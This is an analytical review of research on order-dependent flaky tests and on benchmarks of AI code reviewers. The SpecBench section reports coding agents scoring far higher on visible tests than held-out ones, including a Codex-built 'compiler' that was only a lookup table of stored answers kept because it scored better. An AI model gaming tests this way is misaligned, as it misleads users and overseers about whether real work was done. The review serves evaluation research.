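A test is order-dependent if it passes when the test suite runs in one order and fails when it runs in another. Iqbal, Begum and Sakib (2025), in *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests*, add that the same order must always give the same result. This distinguishes order-dependent tests from those that fail because of timing or random numbers.

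A victim is a test that passes alone but fails after a polluter, which is a test that changes state the victim relies on. `test_dollars` and `test_yen` pollute each other, so whichever runs second fails. A cleaner is a test that happens to reset the state, for instance by setting `_rate` back to `None`, so the victim passes if a cleaner runs between the polluter and the victim.

A brittle test has the opposite problem, failing when run alone and passing only after another test has set up what it needs. Suppose one test replaces `load_rate` with a mock that returns 1, calls `quote`, and restores the real function. A later test prices a basket in dollars with no mock. Without an internet connection, the later test should fail because it can't look up the rate, but it passes because `_rate` still holds the 1 from the first test.

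### Why testers sample the orders

When a suite passes in its usual order, running each test alone will expose the brittle tests. It won't expose a victim whose polluter runs later, because that victim passes both alone and in the usual order. Running the suite in reverse can expose that victim, because the polluter then runs first. But if a cleaner runs between the two, it also runs between them in reverse, and the victim still passes.

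Running every order would settle the matter, but ten tests have 3,628,800 possible orders. At one second per run, that takes exactly six weeks.

Testers therefore run tests in random order to expose these failures. With one polluter, one victim and no cleaners, half of all random orders fail. Each cleaner lowers the chance of failure, because the victim fails only if the polluter runs before it with no cleaner in between. With *k* cleaners the chance is 1/(*k* + 2), or one in twelve for ten cleaners. Iqbal and colleagues report that in some projects a random order has only a 1.2% chance of failing. At that rate, a tester needs about 250 random orders for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

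Testers can choose the orders more efficiently with a Tuscan square, a mathematical arrangement that can place every test directly after every other test at least once, using about as many orders as there are tests. No cleaner can run between two adjacent tests, so for ten tests, ten or eleven orders can catch most of the failures that all 3.6 million possible orders would. They can still miss a failure that needs three tests in a particular sequence. Even this takes a long time for a large suite, so testers usually rearrange only the tests within each class and the order of the classes.

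Iqbal and colleagues cut the work further by reading the test code first. They kept only tests that share a static field (roughly Java's version of a module variable) with another test in the same class. This reduced the number of test runs by 72% on average and kept every known order-dependent test in 23 of 27 Java modules. Simple text analysis can evidently find a lot of shared state, but this filter would skip both tests of `quote`, because `_rate` belongs to the shop's module and neither test mentions it.

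### How common order dependence is

The largest Python study predates AI coding agents. Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, ran the tests of 22,352 open-source projects 200 times in a fixed order and 200 times in random orders. They found 7,571 flaky tests, meaning tests that both passed and failed on unchanged code. Of these, 4,461 (59%) were order-dependent. The researchers then ran those tests alone and classified 3,168 as victims and 738 as brittle, but couldn't classify the other 555.

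Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript*, examined 81 projects that use the Jest test framework. They shuffled individual tests, groups of tests and whole test files, with up to ten orders at each level, and ran each order ten times. They found 52 order-dependent tests by shuffling individual tests and three more by shuffling groups. Each of the 55 failed in all ten runs of the order that exposed it, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

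Of the 52 cases, 39 involved shared mocks and 13 involved shared files. In a typical mock case, from a project that imitates a web browser's functions, two tests call the same mock, and one of them also checks that the mock has been called exactly once. If the other test runs first, this check fails because the mock has been called twice.

Some cases labelled "shared files" are closer to module state. In the project `jest-junit`, two tests load the same file with `require`, which keeps the loaded object in memory and returns it to both. If one test changes the object, the other sees the change, even though nothing is written to disk. By contrast, two tests in `jest-image-snapshot` need image files that an earlier test saved.

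Hashemi and colleagues describe order dependence as notably rare in JavaScript compared with Python and Java. Their raw count is small, but so is their sample:

| | Python (Gruber and colleagues) | JavaScript (Hashemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 22,352 | 81 |
| Tests | 876,186 | 6,398 |
| Order-dependent tests | 4,461 | 55 |
| Share of all tests | 0.51% | 0.86% |
| Random orders | 200 | up to 10 per level |

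The JavaScript figure is higher as a share of tests, but one project supplied 35 of the 55, and without it the share drops to 0.32%. The number of orders run also matters. Gruber and colleagues estimate that ten runs find at most 54% of order-dependent tests on average, and that a tester needs 31 random orders to be 95% sure about a typical one. Hashemi and colleagues say that more orders didn't change their results, so their suites may have needed fewer. I wouldn't rank the languages on this evidence.

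### Isolation can hide the fault

Shuffling whole test files exposed nothing in any of the 49 JavaScript projects where the researchers could try it, probably because Jest gives each test file its own copy of the modules it loads. This makes the suite more reliable but also makes something like `_rate` harder to find. If the shop's program were in JavaScript, with the dollar test in one file and the yen test in another, both tests would pass in every order. But the real shop serves all its customers from one running program, so it would still charge somebody 10 yen for a ten-dollar item.

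The usual repairs carry the same risk. Hashemi and colleagues fixed 34 of the 39 mock failures by clearing all mocks before each test. This is the right repair for a mock, which exists only during testing. The equivalent repair for `quote` is to set `_rate` to `None` before each test. The suite then passes in any order, but the function is still broken.

Many teams also rerun a failed test and accept it if it passes once. Gruber and colleagues warn that this can mask real bugs, because the fault may be in the program rather than the test. It would mask this bug if the rerun restarted the program.

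### Tests that models write

Even before language models were used to write tests, automatically generated tests could give results that depended on which tests had run earlier. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically revisiting the test independence assumption*, studied four real programs and found such tests in every suite, whether people or tools had written it.

Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, had GPT-4o and Mistral Large add tests to the existing test files of four database systems. They ran the new tests repeatedly and found 115 flaky ones. Of these, 72 relied on a row order that the database doesn't guarantee, and 12 left behind state that affected later runs.

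Nine of those 12 came from a single file in SAP HANA, a commercial database. Both models had called an existing helper function that increases a counter and never resets it. The developers' own tests had the same fault, so the models copied it from the file they were extending. People also make this mistake without AI. All 13 flaky tests in MySQL's existing suite left state behind. In Berndt and colleagues' example, a test counts events in static variables, which start at zero only the first time the test runs.

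The figure of 12 is a poor measure of how often one generated test breaks another. The researchers ran each C++ test in its own container and each file of database queries in a fixed order, which removed most opportunities for such interference.

### SpecBench: features tested singly and together

Each test of `quote` uses one currency, and the fault appears only when a program uses two. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole programs, with 30 tasks ranging from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). An agent gets a written specification and visible tests, which it can run as often as it likes. The researchers then score the program on held-out tests that the agent never saw.

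The visible tests mostly check one feature each. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification requires the combinations, and the reference program for each task passes both sets. The measure is the visible score minus the held-out score, in percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues ran Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode about 2,000 times in total, using several different models with OpenCode. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied much more. For Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the average gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points under each of the three search strategies tested. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, but no model's gap reached zero.

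Gaps also grew with the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. The researchers fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and it rises by 27 points for every tenfold increase in length (28 in the paper's abstract). I trust the direction more than the slope, because length explains only about a fifth of the variation in that fit (R² = 0.21) and the runs come from 30 tasks, eight of them long. Even thousands of repeated runs on these tasks can't separate the effect of length from the effects of other features of compilers and kernels.

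Some individual programs make the measure easier to understand:

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database with separate feature handlers | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C "compiler" built from a lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Earlier, genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

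The database is the most relevant example for module state. The agent wrote separate code for each feature, and each piece worked on its own. But the grouping code had no access to the columns that the joining code had added, so a query that used both failed. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of isolation to be the most common failure. It is the reverse of the fault in `quote`, which shares a rate between calls that should be independent. Tests that exercise one call or one feature at a time miss both faults.

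The lookup table is much cruder. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but the search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Such exploits were rare, and anyone who opened the file would presumably have noticed this one, so it was hidden only from the tests.

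### What the SpecBench gap measures

Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap", meaning that the agent put a high test score ahead of what the user wanted. The lookup table fits that description. The name seems too strong for the database, and the researchers say that the agent wasn't cheating deliberately. Combining features is also harder than writing them one by one, so an honest agent with limited ability would show a gap too.

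One of their experiments helps to separate the two explanations. They added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged. The gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the visible tests required it. But the database has only 11 held-out tests, so that drop amounts to about three tests. For the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed.

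A small gap isn't proof of quality either, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. The gap also depends on which behaviours the held-out tests cover. Claude's C Compiler handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features, and most of the points it lost were for accepting invalid programs. Those tests check a neglected part of the specification rather than a combination of features. About half of its held-out tests also came from the GCC suite that its developer had built it against, so they were hardly new.

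### Do reviewers notice module state?

Nobody seems to have published how often human or model reviewers detect module state in AI-generated code. Broader bug-finding studies, such as *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (2025), mix beginner mistakes, security holes and faults from large libraries, so an overall score would be weak evidence of how often reviewers catch this one kind of fault.

The indirect evidence supports the narrower claim that a passing test suite shouldn't reassure a reviewer much. Thousands of order-dependent tests survived in published Python projects, and SpecBench's agents wrote programs that passed nearly all the single-feature tests but failed when features were combined. The test results don't show whether the Python developers overlooked the shared state when they read the code. Some probably did, but others may have known about it and relied on a fixed order.

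The detection rate would be fairly easy to measure directly. A tester could make two variants of the old `quote`, one that stores a single exchange rate for all currencies and one that stores a rate for each. For a fair comparison, both should use a module-level dictionary, with a constant key in the faulty variant and the currency as the key in the other. Running the dollar and yen tests in both orders would confirm which variant is faulty. A reviewer who distrusts every cache would object to both variants, which would raise the false alarm rate.

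## AI reviewers tested on planted bugs and on past bugs

The test proposed for `quote` would measure one kind of fault, while the published tests of AI reviewers are larger and mix bugs of every kind. Scoring a reviewer requires pull requests with known faults. Some testers plant the faults, some use past changes later found to have caused bugs, and some use human reviewers' comments as the answer key. The choice of method seems to matter a lot. GPT-5.2, working from little more than the changed lines, found 27% of the listed faults in one benchmark and 47% in another.

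### Planting bugs by hand and by model

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had caught it in review. The researchers used these examples to train and test the critic. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

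Later benchmarks use a model instead of contractors to plant bugs, or use real bugs from a project's history. *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review*, from Qodo, a company that sells an AI reviewer, describes planting bugs with a model. An agent extracted coding rules from each open-source project's documentation and code, and people checked them. The team then collected merged pull requests that changed at least three files and 50 to 15,000 lines, leaving out any that the project had reverted or immediately followed with a fix. A model edited each pull request to break some of the project's rules without changing what the code did. It then added one to three functional bugs, such as logic errors, race conditions or resource leaks. The team checked every altered pull request twice and added any problems it found that hadn't been planted to the answer key.

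The test set contains 100 pull requests with 580 issues. A comment counts as a hit only if it describes an issue and points to the right file and line. A comment that matches nothing in the answer key counts as a false positive. Qodo's product had the highest F1 score, 60.1%, ahead of seven competitors. Several of the others had high precision (the share of a reviewer's comments that match a listed issue) but found few of the issues.

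The score is a limited measure of how well reviewers find bugs, because it also counts other issues. Each of the 100 pull requests has one to three functional bugs, for a total of at most 300, so at least 280 of the 580 issues must be broken rules or problems from the final check. The broken rules are designed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so they can't be hidden behaviours. A separate score for the functional bugs would be more useful here. Qodo also had the original, clean version of each pull request, but it doesn't describe any reviews of these.

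### Reviewing an old change again

Testers who use past bugs don't have to invent any. According to Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks*, a survey of such tests, its competitor Greptile took 50 bug fixes from five projects and traced each back to the change that had introduced the bug. Several products then reviewed those changes. Greptile reported that its own product caught 41 of the 50 bugs (82%). Unrelated false alarms didn't affect the score.

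The Linux kernel reviewer Sashiko, which Google developed, went through a similar test. In *False positive identification rate*, a 2026 comment on the news site LWN, a reader called Paf reports that Sashiko caught about half of the bugs in patches that developers had merged and later had to fix. The figure is second-hand, but the test is useful because human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs.

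Another reader objected that the test leaves out Sashiko's other comments. A convincing false alarm could lead developers to introduce a new bug. Paf replied that, in his own use, Sashiko's firm claims that something was a bug had never been wrong, though its more tentative comments were less good. One user's experience can't replace a measured false alarm rate.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, built a larger replay test from SWE-bench. They took the lines that each human patch removes and used `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find the pull request those lines came from. They kept the cases that traced back to exactly one pull request and that a model classified as detectable in review. This left 174 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 584 of the 2,294 in the full set. The agents reviewed each old pull request without being told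 what was wrong with it.

The last commit to change a line may only have moved it, without introducing the bug. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced bugs in much the same way, but then had a model check whether the blamed lines had introduced them. The model confirmed only 736 of 1,168 cases (63%). Pereira and colleagues checked their smaller set by hand but don't describe testing for this problem. Their screening model also used the later fix, rather than the pull request under review, to judge whether a bug was detectable. Some of the bugs that agents "missed" may therefore have been impossible to find in the pull request.

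### Does pressing for more bugs add noise?

Pereira and colleagues compared two ways of using a model. One agent reviewed the changed lines in a single pass. The other, based on a method called Reflexion, was instructed to go back over its first review and find the bugs it had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted every comment into hits on the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise (comments that were wrong, irrelevant or trivial). The last column below divides the combined number of hits and valid suggestions by the number of noise comments.

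| Model and agent | Detection rate | Precision | Useful comments | Useful comments per noise comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 27.0% | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2, pressed for more | 32.8% | 5.1% | 66.1% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 18.4% | 3.5% | 74.3% | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, pressed for more | 27.6% | 3.2% | 47.7% | 0.91 |

The precision figures look terrible mainly because each pull request has only one listed bug, so a valid comment about anything else lowers them. The ratio in the last column is a fairer guide to what a developer would have to read. It fell by more than half for both models. (The paper's text calls this "a drop of 1.95" for GPT-5.2, but its table shows a drop from 5.11 to 1.95.)

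Only GPT-5-mini wrote more comments in total when pressed. By the paper's definitions, the total is the number of hits divided by the precision. For GPT-5.2, it fell from about 1,320 to 1,120, as useful comments fell by a third and noise rose from about 216 comments to 379. For GPT-5-mini, the total rose from about 910 to 1,500, and nearly all of the increase was noise.

The same team did not reproduce this finding in its next experiment. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the comparison on 174 pull requests with four models and three model judges. With every model, the pressed agent now found more known bugs and made a larger share of useful comments, although for GPT-5.2 the increase in detection was too small to rule out chance.

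The main text doesn't explain the reversal, and differences in the prompts make it hard to interpret. In the new version, the pressed agent's first instructions tell it to report only issues it is confident are real bugs, but the single-pass agent gets no such instruction. The extra usefulness may come from that instruction rather than from the second look. Pressing an agent for more bugs can make the useful comments harder to find, as it did in March, but it doesn't always have that effect.

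The judges also add uncertainty. When the three scored identical comments, they agreed on which agents were better but not on how good each one was. Three human experts who labelled 60 comments had pairwise agreement of only 0.48 to 0.75. Deciding whether a comment matches one known bug seems easier. In the test by Yang and colleagues, three model judges agreed almost perfectly on this, and their verdicts closely matched human labels on a sample of 40.

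The best systems in the November test found only about a third of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1%, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A team that chose a reviewer by how sensible its comments sounded could easily choose one that finds few bugs.

### Models released in mid-2026

The two models in the first CR-Bench test were from 2025, and neither agent could run code or open other files. Yang and colleagues tested newer models in an agent that could do both. Their public benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each contains a known bug, which in half the cases a human reviewer pointed out before the project merged the change and in the other half surfaced afterwards. The agents ranked their own comments by severity, and the researchers counted how often the top-ranked comments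 included the known bug.

| Model | Before merging: top comment | Before merging: top five | After merging: top comment | After merging: top five | Average comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.4% | 59.1% | 27.0% | 36.4% | 2.1 to 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 65.6% | 29.6% | 49.0% | 2.7 to 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.3% | 79.6% | 36.2% | 64.2% | 5.8 to 6.8 |

These detection rates are much higher than CR-Bench's. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but the bugs, the tools and the checking also differ.

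The researchers emphasise the rise in detection from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 to 71.9% for Opus 5, released five months later, averaged over both halves. These figures cover the top five comments, but Opus 4.6 usually wrote only two or three. On the top comment alone, the average rises from 36.2% to about 42.3%, so most of the gain comes from comments further down the list. CRBugBench doesn't measure precision, so it can't show whether those comments are mostly correct, which would make Opus 5 a far better reviewer, or mostly false alarms, which would mean the gain comes partly from writing more comments.

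The researchers also report that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This follows from the benchmark's design, which counts people as catching every bug in the half that came from their own comments and none in the other half. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of that other half, so the combined figure is the average of 100% and 64.2%.

The same models did worse on 800 pull requests from two large private codebases, with drops of up to 25.5%. There, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public set. After adjusting for other factors such as the size of the change, Yang and colleagues found that the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when the changed lines showed it. The agents mostly read and searched, and even Opus 5 ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps. Some agents also accepted a misleading description or code comment as accurate.

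The spread is similar for security bugs. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight agents reviewed 265 changes to C, C++ and Rust projects, each with a known vulnerability. Individual agents found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, and 23 were missed by all eight. Most of these tests have no clean version of each item for comparison. This one includes a repaired version of each, but it is only known to be free of that one vulnerability. A warning about something else in it could be correct, so the researchers don't claim to measure precision.

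### Human comments as the answer key

Bugs that surface later are only part of what reviewers look for. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, collected 350 pull requests with substantive comments by human reviewers and tested eight models on 100 of them. Given only the changed lines and a short summary, the models raised between 21% and 31% of the issues that people had raised. (The abstract gives the lower end as 15%, which doesn't match the table of results.)

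Human reviewers overlook things, so an AI comment that matches none of theirs may still be right. Kumar used GPT-5.2 to sort the unmatched comments into plausible and fabricated ones. It classed 19% of all GPT-4o's comments and 42% of all Llama 3.3 70B's as fabricated. These percentages don't measure how often the models raise false alarms on clean code.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, tried to complete the answer key instead. They started with 391 issues from human reviews of 200 pull requests in ten languages. Six models then reviewed the same pull requests, and 80 software engineers checked the results, which added 1,114 issues for a total of 1,505. The researchers tested five models in two main ways. The model either saw each changed section with the pull request's title and description, or worked inside Claude Code, where it could explore the project.

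| Model | Changed section: detection rate | Changed section: precision | Claude Code: detection rate | Claude Code: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 8.7% | 10.1% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.1% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.5% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 11.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.6% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 27.4% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 15.3% |

GPT-5.2 reached 47.1%, but it wrote so many comments that few developers would accept it as a reviewer. Its hits and precision imply roughly 10,100 comments, or about 50 per pull request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code wrote about two per pull request, and four in ten of them matched a listed issue.

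All five models were among the six that helped write the answer key, and models wrote 74% of the issues in it. A model is credited with a detection when it repeats its own earlier comment, while a sound comment that none of the six made before counts against it. The engineers' checks should have removed wrong issues, but they couldn't add issues that neither the original reviewers nor the models had raised. The 47% probably overstates the share of all faults that GPT-5.2 would find.

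### More context sometimes makes reviews worse

Kumar tested eight models on the changed lines alone, then added surrounding code, then added outlines of the tests. All eight had lower overall scores with the fullest context than with the changed lines alone, even though more context ought to help reviewers find hidden behaviours, which often do their harm in another file. He says that every model got steadily worse as he added context, but two models' scores rose slightly at the last step.

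Kumar's explanation is that extra material distracts the model from the changed lines. A simpler explanation is that the model received less of the change. The total allowance grew only from 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (short pieces of text), and the target for the changed code in the fullest version was 40%, or about 1,000 tokens. The average pull request in the set adds 218 lines and removes 63, and a change of that size would rarely fit in 1,000 tokens. If a file would have exceeded the limit, the software left out the whole file. A fair test would include the whole change in every version and add the extra material to it.

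AACR-Bench tested two ways of choosing three similar pieces of code from the project to add to the prompt. Pieces chosen by an embedding model, which compares texts by meaning, made almost no difference to Claude's or GPT-5.2's results. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude's F1 score fell from 14.5% to 10.0% with BM25, which matches words. In their main table, Claude found 35.8% of the issues with BM25, but their breakdown by type of issue implies 43.6%, so the main table's BM25 rows are probably mislabelled.

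Zhang and colleagues also labelled each issue by how much code a reviewer needs to see to find it. Without any extra code, GPT-5.2 found 51% of the issues visible in the changed section and 43% of those labelled as requiring the whole repository. Either many of those labels are wrong, or a model can often guess, without seeing the other code, that a change will break something elsewhere.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an older benchmark, ContextCRBench, in which eight models judged the quality of changed sections of code. The correct answer depended on whether the project had merged the change, and the sample was half merged and half unmerged. Adding the issue and pull request descriptions, which explain the purpose of a change, raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 30% to 65%, but its accuracy rose only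 from 24% to 51%, about what a coin toss would achieve. When the task was to find the line that a reviewer had commented on, the descriptions helped the four closed models slightly and the four open ones not at all.

### Vendors that rank themselves first

In *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, Jai (2026) surveyed the benchmarks that companies had published by February 2026 and found that each company's product came first in its own benchmark. He doesn't accuse the companies of cheating. A benchmark's designers choose the projects, decide what counts as a bug, and set the rules for partial matches, and those choices can favour a product whose developers think the same way.

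His best example is Greptile. Another vendor, Augment, later ran its own test on the same five projects, and Greptile's product scored 45%, compared with 82% in the first test. Qodo explains that Augment had added issues missing from the original answer key and also calculated precision. This partly reconciles the scores, since a product can find 41 of 50 chosen bugs and still miss most of a longer list. Greptile's 24-point lead over the next product in the first test is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way if the two products' results are treated as independent.

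Jai also objects that models invented the bugs in Qodo's benchmark and decided which comments matched them, and that there is no evidence the bugs resemble those that people write. He adds that Qodo hadn't published the list of injected bugs, so nobody else could repeat the scoring.

Qodo acknowledges that it ran the test itself, chose the projects and the mix of issues, and can't show that injected bugs match natural ones. In its defence, it points out that people validated the answer key, that every product reviewed the same pull requests, and that it has published its scoring rules and the products' reviews. That does not fully answer Jai's complaint about the missing list. On the same page, Qodo also calls its product the best for large engineering organisations, which is a bigger claim than the limits it acknowledges allow.

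Jai works for DeepSource, which also sells an AI reviewer and runs its own benchmark. He discloses this and acknowledges that the benchmark covers only security and that no outsider has verified it. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.5, isn't told which product each comment came from. The benchmark uses 165 real vulnerabilities, so DeepSource has a commercial reason to prefer real bugs to planted ones, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. Testing the argument would require running the same reviewers on planted and natural bugs in similar code, which neither company reports doing.

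An independent tester can remove the conflict of interest, but measuring how well reviewers find bugs is still difficult. Martian, which doesn't sell any of the products it ranks, tracks how developers respond to AI reviewers in public projects, and it ranked CodeRabbit first. But Qodo notes that the products worked on different code, and that Martian counts the comments developers acted on. Developers may ignore a correct warning or accept a harmless suggestion, and nobody knows how many bugs the reviewers missed.

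### Where quirks, module state and side effects would appear

None of these benchmarks gives separate results for lost quirks, module state or side effects. CR-Bench has the closest category, "structural" bugs, which includes the use of stale data and so would cover the exchange rate stored in `_rate`. But that category also includes wrong conditions, bad arithmetic and missing branches, and it makes up 83% of the 174 verified cases.

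Lost quirks might fall under "compatibility", which covers changes that stop other software from working with the program. In Pereira and colleagues' November test, GPT-5.2 found 12.8% of the compatibility bugs in a single pass and 43.6% when pressed for more. This was the largest gain in any group they considered big enough to interpret. The percentages are averages over three judges and are consistent with a group of only 13 bugs, so the gain would be about four bugs.

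SWE-PRBench, AACR-Bench and CRBugBench instead sort faults by where the evidence for them is, so their categories don't correspond to the three kinds of hidden behaviour. In the rewritten `quote`, both `items.sort()` and the new rounding are in the changed lines, but the code they break is elsewhere, possibly in another repository. A reviewer could therefore be good at finding faults that are evident from the changed lines and still approve the new `quote`.

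Planting bugs could fill this gap most easily, because the tester chooses which bugs to plant. Qodo's method would work if the model added only one kind of bug, either unrequested changes to arguments or caches with incomplete keys, and the reviewers also saw the original code without the bugs.

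## The same code with a different question or label

A tester can keep the code the same and change the reviewer's instructions, instead of planting a bug under fixed instructions. If a model reads the same file twice and gets a hint about heavy traffic only the second time, a change in its verdict can't be due to the code. Models also vary from run to run, so the tester has to repeat each condition. *Articulate but Wrong* similarly requested each Python 2 rewrite in three phrasings. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, by Moon, Hwang and colleagues, instead varied names, comments and formatting without changing what the code did, and found that these changes biased models acting as judges.

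### "What happens if 1,000 clients hit this?"

In *The Bug That Shipped*, KatanaLarp (2026) tested how much the review question matters. Five models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5) wrote code for ten tasks that often go wrong on live services, and each then reviewed its own code in the same session. The author reports that, over more than 3,700 trials, open-ended reviews caught 13% of the failures that depend on how a program is deployed, while pointed questions caught 100%.

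One task was a function that retries a failed web request. The version on the author's blog, Vagabond Research, waits twice as long after each failure. The first line below is the model's, and the second adds the usual remedy:

```python
# original
time.sleep(backoff * (2 ** attempt))

# with a random variation in the wait
time.sleep(backoff * (2 ** attempt) * random.uniform(0.5, 1.5))
```

If a payment service goes down and requests from 1,000 clients fail at the same moment, the original code makes all the clients retry one second later, and again two seconds after that. Such a burst, called a thundering herd, can stop an overloaded server from recovering. The random variation, called jitter, spreads the retries out.

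In open reviews, Opus 4.6 identified the missing jitter in 4% of trials and Codex-5.3 in 63%. One review concluded, "The logic is sound." When KatanaLarp asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used the function at the same time, every model described the failure and recommended jitter.

The question names the condition that causes the failure, so the model only has to work out the consequence. KatanaLarp concedes that a gap was to be expected, but was surprised by its size. The article's opening describes the questions as asking "what could break in production", but the examples are much narrower. One asks what happens when two copies of a task scheduler run behind a load balancer, which divides traffic between servers. In open review, four of the five models never raised that problem, and the fifth did so 8% of the time. A general question about production would be a fairer test of whether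 models can find these failures with a little prompting, but the article gives no separate results for one.

The pointed questions also supply facts about the contract. The retry function's code doesn't show how many users it will have, and by default it gives up after three attempts and three seconds of waiting. A reviewer who knew only that could reasonably treat jitter as a minor improvement. The models did much better when the fault was in the code itself. For example, Opus 4.6 caught the thread-safety problem 99% of the time.

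KatanaLarp reports no trials on correct code, which is a bigger gap. A model that warned about a thundering herd whenever a question mentioned 1,000 clients would also score 100%. Asking the same question about the correct version, which has jitter, would reveal these false alarms.

This work is by one pseudonymous author and was not peer reviewed, and data collection was unfinished at publication. The prompts, responses and scoring scripts are public, so someone else could add the missing control. Repeating the reviews in a fresh session would also be useful. KatanaLarp thinks the original session gave the models their best chance, but the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found suggests otherwise.

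### Requests for explanations and fixes

Jin and Chen did include correct code. Their full experiment covered more than 700 Python tasks from three benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) and used three prompts. The plain prompt asked only for a verdict, the second also asked for a short explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was no.

The table gives the false alarm and miss rates as percentages.

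| Model | Prompt | HumanEval: false alarms | HumanEval: misses | MBPP: false alarms | MBPP: misses | QuixBugs: false alarms | QuixBugs: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain | 26.2 | 2.4 | 35.9 | 3.7 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | Explain | 58.5 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | Explain and fix | 73.2 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Plain | 25.6 | 8.5 | 34.7 | 10.3 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
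| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Explain | 23.2 | 7.3 | 35.1 | 11.1 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Explain and fix | 34.1 | 5.5 | 39.6 | 7.7 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plain | 26.2 | 2.4 | 58.5 | 6.6 | 40.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Explain | 34.1 | 1.2 | 55.7 | 6.9 | 40.0 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Explain and fix | 36.0 | 0.6 | 62.3 | 5.4 | 50.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 57.3 | 17.1 | 74.7 | 3.6 | 52.5 | 27.5 |
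| Llama 3.1 8B | Explain | 86.6 | 6.7 | 91.9 | 0.4 | 87.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explain and fix | 84.1 | 6.1 | 88.2 | 1.9 | 77.5 | 30.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Plain | 35.9 | 6.7 | 60.9 | 5.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Explain | 31.1 | 14.6 | 47.8 | 7.1 | 32.5 | 40.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Explain and fix | 48.8 | 4.9 | 74.3 | 4.3 | 62.5 | 27.5 |

(GPT-4o's MBPP and QuixBugs misses under the third prompt come from a repeat run.)

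Asking for an explanation alone had no consistent effect on the false alarm rate. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised the rate in eight of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in six and left one unchanged. Asking for both an explanation and a fix raised it in all 15. The miss rate usually fell, but by less than the false alarm rate rose, so the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate narrowed in every combination. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the gap shrank from about 71 points to 27. A narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean the model is worse at telling correct code from faulty code, because a greater tendency to reject code can also narrow it.

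On MBPP, moving GPT-4o from the plain prompt to the third one prevented about 19 misses but added 267 false alarms.

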